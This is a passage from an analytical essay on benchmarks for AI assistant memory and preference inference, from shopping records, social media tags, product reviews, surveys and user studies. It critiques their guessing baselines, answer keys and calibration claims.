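| Persona Tree | 52.2% | 42.9% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| Mem0 | 44.4% | 42.1% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| *Guessing* | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

All of these scores were better than guessing, but inferring preferences was much harder than remembering facts. After the usual correction for guessing, the best score was 59% for remembering and 31% for inferring. The choice of memory system also mattered much less for inferring, where scores with the stronger reader varied by only about six points, compared with 25 for remembering.

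Even the scores for inferring preferences may partly reflect general knowledge. People shop for socks more often than for violins, so a reader with no information about the user could probably beat 25% by picking popular categories. Wang and colleagues didn't test the readers with an empty memory, which would have measured this advantage.

The frequency counts are a very simple form of memory. They give a click 1 point, browsing 2, a favourite or cart addition 3 and a purchase 5, reduce the points by 10% for each batch that has passed since, and list the top 30 categories. The only language model involved is the reader, which receives the finished list. The counts matched BehaviorMem, the researchers' own system, on remembering. BehaviorMem uses a model to derive patterns from behaviour, then themes, and finally characteristics of the user.

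Systems also rank differently on the two lists. The researchers' example is that LightMem beat A-Mem at remembering but lost to it at inferring. That happened only with the weaker reader, since LightMem won both with the stronger one. With both readers, the frequency counts beat A-Mem by 9 to 11 points at remembering but lost to it by about two at inferring. Counts can show that someone buys nuts every month, but they contain no information about a category the person has never opened.

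With the stronger reader, raw history and BehaviorMem look equal at inference overall, but each did better in a different kind of area. In areas the user had visited a little, raw history found 53.1% of the new categories, against 48.8% for BehaviorMem. In areas the user had never visited, BehaviorMem led by 44.7% to 41.9%. BehaviorMem used about 2,000 tokens, compared with 7,300 for raw history.

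BehaviorMem's stored conclusions contributed little overall. Hiding them from the weaker reader lowered its inferring score from 44.3% to 43.2%. Hiding the plain facts instead lowered the inferring score to 43.8% and the remembering score from 61.2% to 52.9%. The reader could apparently do most of the inferring itself from a record of what the user had looked at.

The comparison puts systems designed for conversation at a disadvantage. Each had to write out its memory before anyone knew which categories would be on the list, so Mem0 listed its most recent facts, up to 8,000 tokens, and never ran its search. The raw history had the same limit, so for a heavy shopper it covered only the latest part of the record. Recent events are probably the most useful ones anyway in a test of what people do in the next couple of weeks.

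### What the next purchase can and cannot show

The advantage of using later behaviour as an answer key is that no tester has to decide what the user likes. But a purchase shows only that somebody wanted something, which is weaker evidence than a stated taste, and that person may not be the account holder. The violin would have counted as a correct answer if the shopper had once looked at guitars. BehaviorMemBench also ignores refunds and items removed from the cart, so a jacket that the user hated and returned still counts as evidence of an interest in jackets.

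The absence of a purchase is even weaker evidence of what someone likes. Someone who has just bought a tent may love camping and not look at another tent for ten years. If the tent category is among the wrong options, a system that remembers the user's love of camping may choose it and lose a mark. The stronger reader chose 31.7% of such previously visited categories on the remembering list when given the frequency counts, and 22.6% when given the raw history. Some of these will have been interests that had ended, and others will have been continuing interests that needed no shopping that fortnight.

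*StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test with the same lead author, applied the same method to over 120,000 posts by 7,451 users of five Chinese social media platforms. Instead of product categories, the model picks the topics a user will post about next, mostly from the tags people attach to their posts. In one published example, the user is a graduate student of Chinese dialects preparing for a teacher recruitment exam. Her first six posts include one comparing skincare lotions, with seven tags, and several about studying and wasting time. The model sees 28 tags and has to pick seven.

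In her next batch she reused three tags about being a student and added four, on graduation, graduates, scholarships and looking for an internship. None of the seven skincare tags came back, so they all count as faded interests. That label correctly predicts her next few posts, but it is doubtful as a description of her, since she presumably still uses skincare products. An assistant that stored "compares skincare products" would have learned something true and useful but lost marks for relying on it.

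This affects how to read the test's main finding, that models keep choosing old interests. The 14 models picked between 48% and 72% of the tags that users had recently used and then dropped, and under 10% of nearly every other kind of wrong tag. Reviewers judged 713 of the 753 correct tags to be signs of genuine interest, not marketing or platform clutter. But these were the tags people went on to use, and nobody checked whether the dropped tags stood for interests that had ended.

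Precise labels also exaggerate change. Only 24% of the correct tags in *StreamProfileBench* were ones the user had used before, but the figure rose to 44% when the researchers grouped similar tags into broad topics. Frequency counts did badly because so few tags were repeated. They recovered 88% of the repeated tags but only 7% of the new ones, and their overall score of 22.0% was slightly below the 23.7% for random picks. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, recovered 70% of the repeated tags and 46% of the new ones, and scored 52.3%. Counting is therefore a better substitute for a language model when people often return to the same label, as they do more reliably when buying nuts than when choosing hashtags.

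### Whether shopping speaks for conversation

People tell an assistant things they don't tell a shop. The customer who buys salted caramels for her sister might well say so when she asks ChatGPT for gift ideas, but the order alone doesn't show who the caramels are for. Shopping records contain no such remarks, so even the facts BehaviorMemBench tests are facts about behaviour.

Conversational memory, by contrast, seems to consist mostly of things people said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used a language model to compare real ChatGPT memories with their users' chat histories. The model graded 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One inferred memory was "User likes Nirvana", from a user who had asked for bands like Nirvana. If those grades are about right, a shopping test covers a kind of inference that accounts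 for a small part of what ChatGPT stores.

The shopping test is still relevant, because people do many things they never mention to a chatbot. *MobileMem*, which proposes a test based on mobile phone use, disputes the assumption that conversation alone can reveal all of a user's preferences. An assistant connected to someone's phone or shopping account would need to infer preferences from both behavior and conversation. But a score on Taobao records is poor evidence of how well the system would infer preferences from chat, where the clues are fewer and come with explanations.

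Product reviews lie somewhere in between, since they contain a purchase, a rating and the buyer's own words. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses years of real Amazon reviews and holds back each person's latest ones. The model has to predict the star rating, rank products by how much the person would want them, and write the review. A rating is better evidence of liking than a purchase, because buyers can give a low rating to something they regret buying.

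On the same book task, the better memory for GPT-5 depended on whether it was predicting how much someone would like a book or which one they would choose. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.33 stars when it read the long history and 0.42 when it used Mem0, but it ranked the right book first 18.4% of the time with Mem0 and 14.6% with the long history.

The rating error should be compared with the error from always guessing the same rating. Suppose a reviewer gives five stars 80% of the time and four stars otherwise. Always predicting five stars would be off by only 0.2 stars on average, without any memory. A system has to do better than that before its predicted ratings show any knowledge of the reviewer.

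### Asking people about themselves

Testers can check an inferred preference, such as a liking for camping, by asking the person. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) compared the interests that 593 users of a short-video platform listed in a survey with those that language models inferred from the same users' viewing histories. For DeepSeek-R1, 62% of the inferred interests matched the user's list, and the model found 60% of the interests on the list. For Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 43% and 50%.

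Fostiropoulos and colleagues used the survey to check a cheaper method that doesn't require one. The method accepts an inferred interest if the history contains enough relevant evidence, for example two likes or shares, or three videos watched at length. It requires more long views than likes or shares because a video may keep playing while nobody is watching. It also allows for a few skipped videos, since someone who loves cooking may still skip a recipe when in a hurry.

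The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between the survey results and a combined score for evidence and specificity, and treats this as validation. However, the correlation covers only eight models, and most of the agreement comes from two small ones that did badly on both measures. Among the other six, the published scores give a correlation of at most 0.2. Counting evidence can identify a poor model, but it doesn't reliably identify the model whose conclusions users would recognise.

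A survey also misses any interest the person forgot to list. Researchers can show people the inferences and ask whether they are true, as Monteiro and colleagues did with the ChatGPT users who rated 77% of inferences accurate. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) reports two similar studies of the general user model (GUM) mentioned earlier. In the first, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails and judged 76% of its conclusions correct. In the second, the system monitored five people's screens for five days, and they judged 79% of its conclusions correct.

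A writer of test cases might not think of these mistakes. One participant's model inferred from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in the scammer's subject. Other models gave too much weight to a recent purchase or a single hobby. One person objected, "The emails I get on this account are not representative of my life." More careful inference could not have fixed that, because the evidence was in another account.

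These percentages are hard to interpret because there is no guessing score to compare them with. Some of the conclusions that participants accepted would be true of nearly anyone, such as that the person values their privacy or knows that investments can lose money. One participant recommended the system as a replacement for zodiac signs, whose descriptions also tend to fit many people. Participants judged only conclusions drawn from their own inboxes. If they had also judged some from a stranger's inbox, without knowing which were which, the share of the stranger's conclusions they accepted would have shown how much of the 76% came from statements that fit nearly anyone.

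The paper describes GUM's confidence ratings as well calibrated. The measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct conclusion counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. GUM scored 0.17 on email. But if 76% of conclusions are correct, giving every one of them a confidence of 0.76 would score

0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76² = 0.18

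so the individual confidences added almost nothing. On the screen recordings GUM scored 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time. The errors came mostly from too little confidence, which the paper considers the safer fault. It is safer if the assistant would otherwise act on a wrong guess, but a system with such scores can't tell its user which of its conclusions to doubt.

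People may also be too easily persuaded. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a companion bot for a month. A model then inferred their values and predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about those values. The predictions matched participants' own answers moderately well on average, but overestimated how much they valued self-direction, or independence, and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants complained that the model relied too heavily on whatever they had happened to mention. Even so, after a two-hour interview in which the model explained its conclusions, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that a system that seems to understand someone is well placed to mislead them. For a tester, the questionnaire answers are better evidence than whether participants were convinced,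 if people give those answers before hearing the model's explanation.
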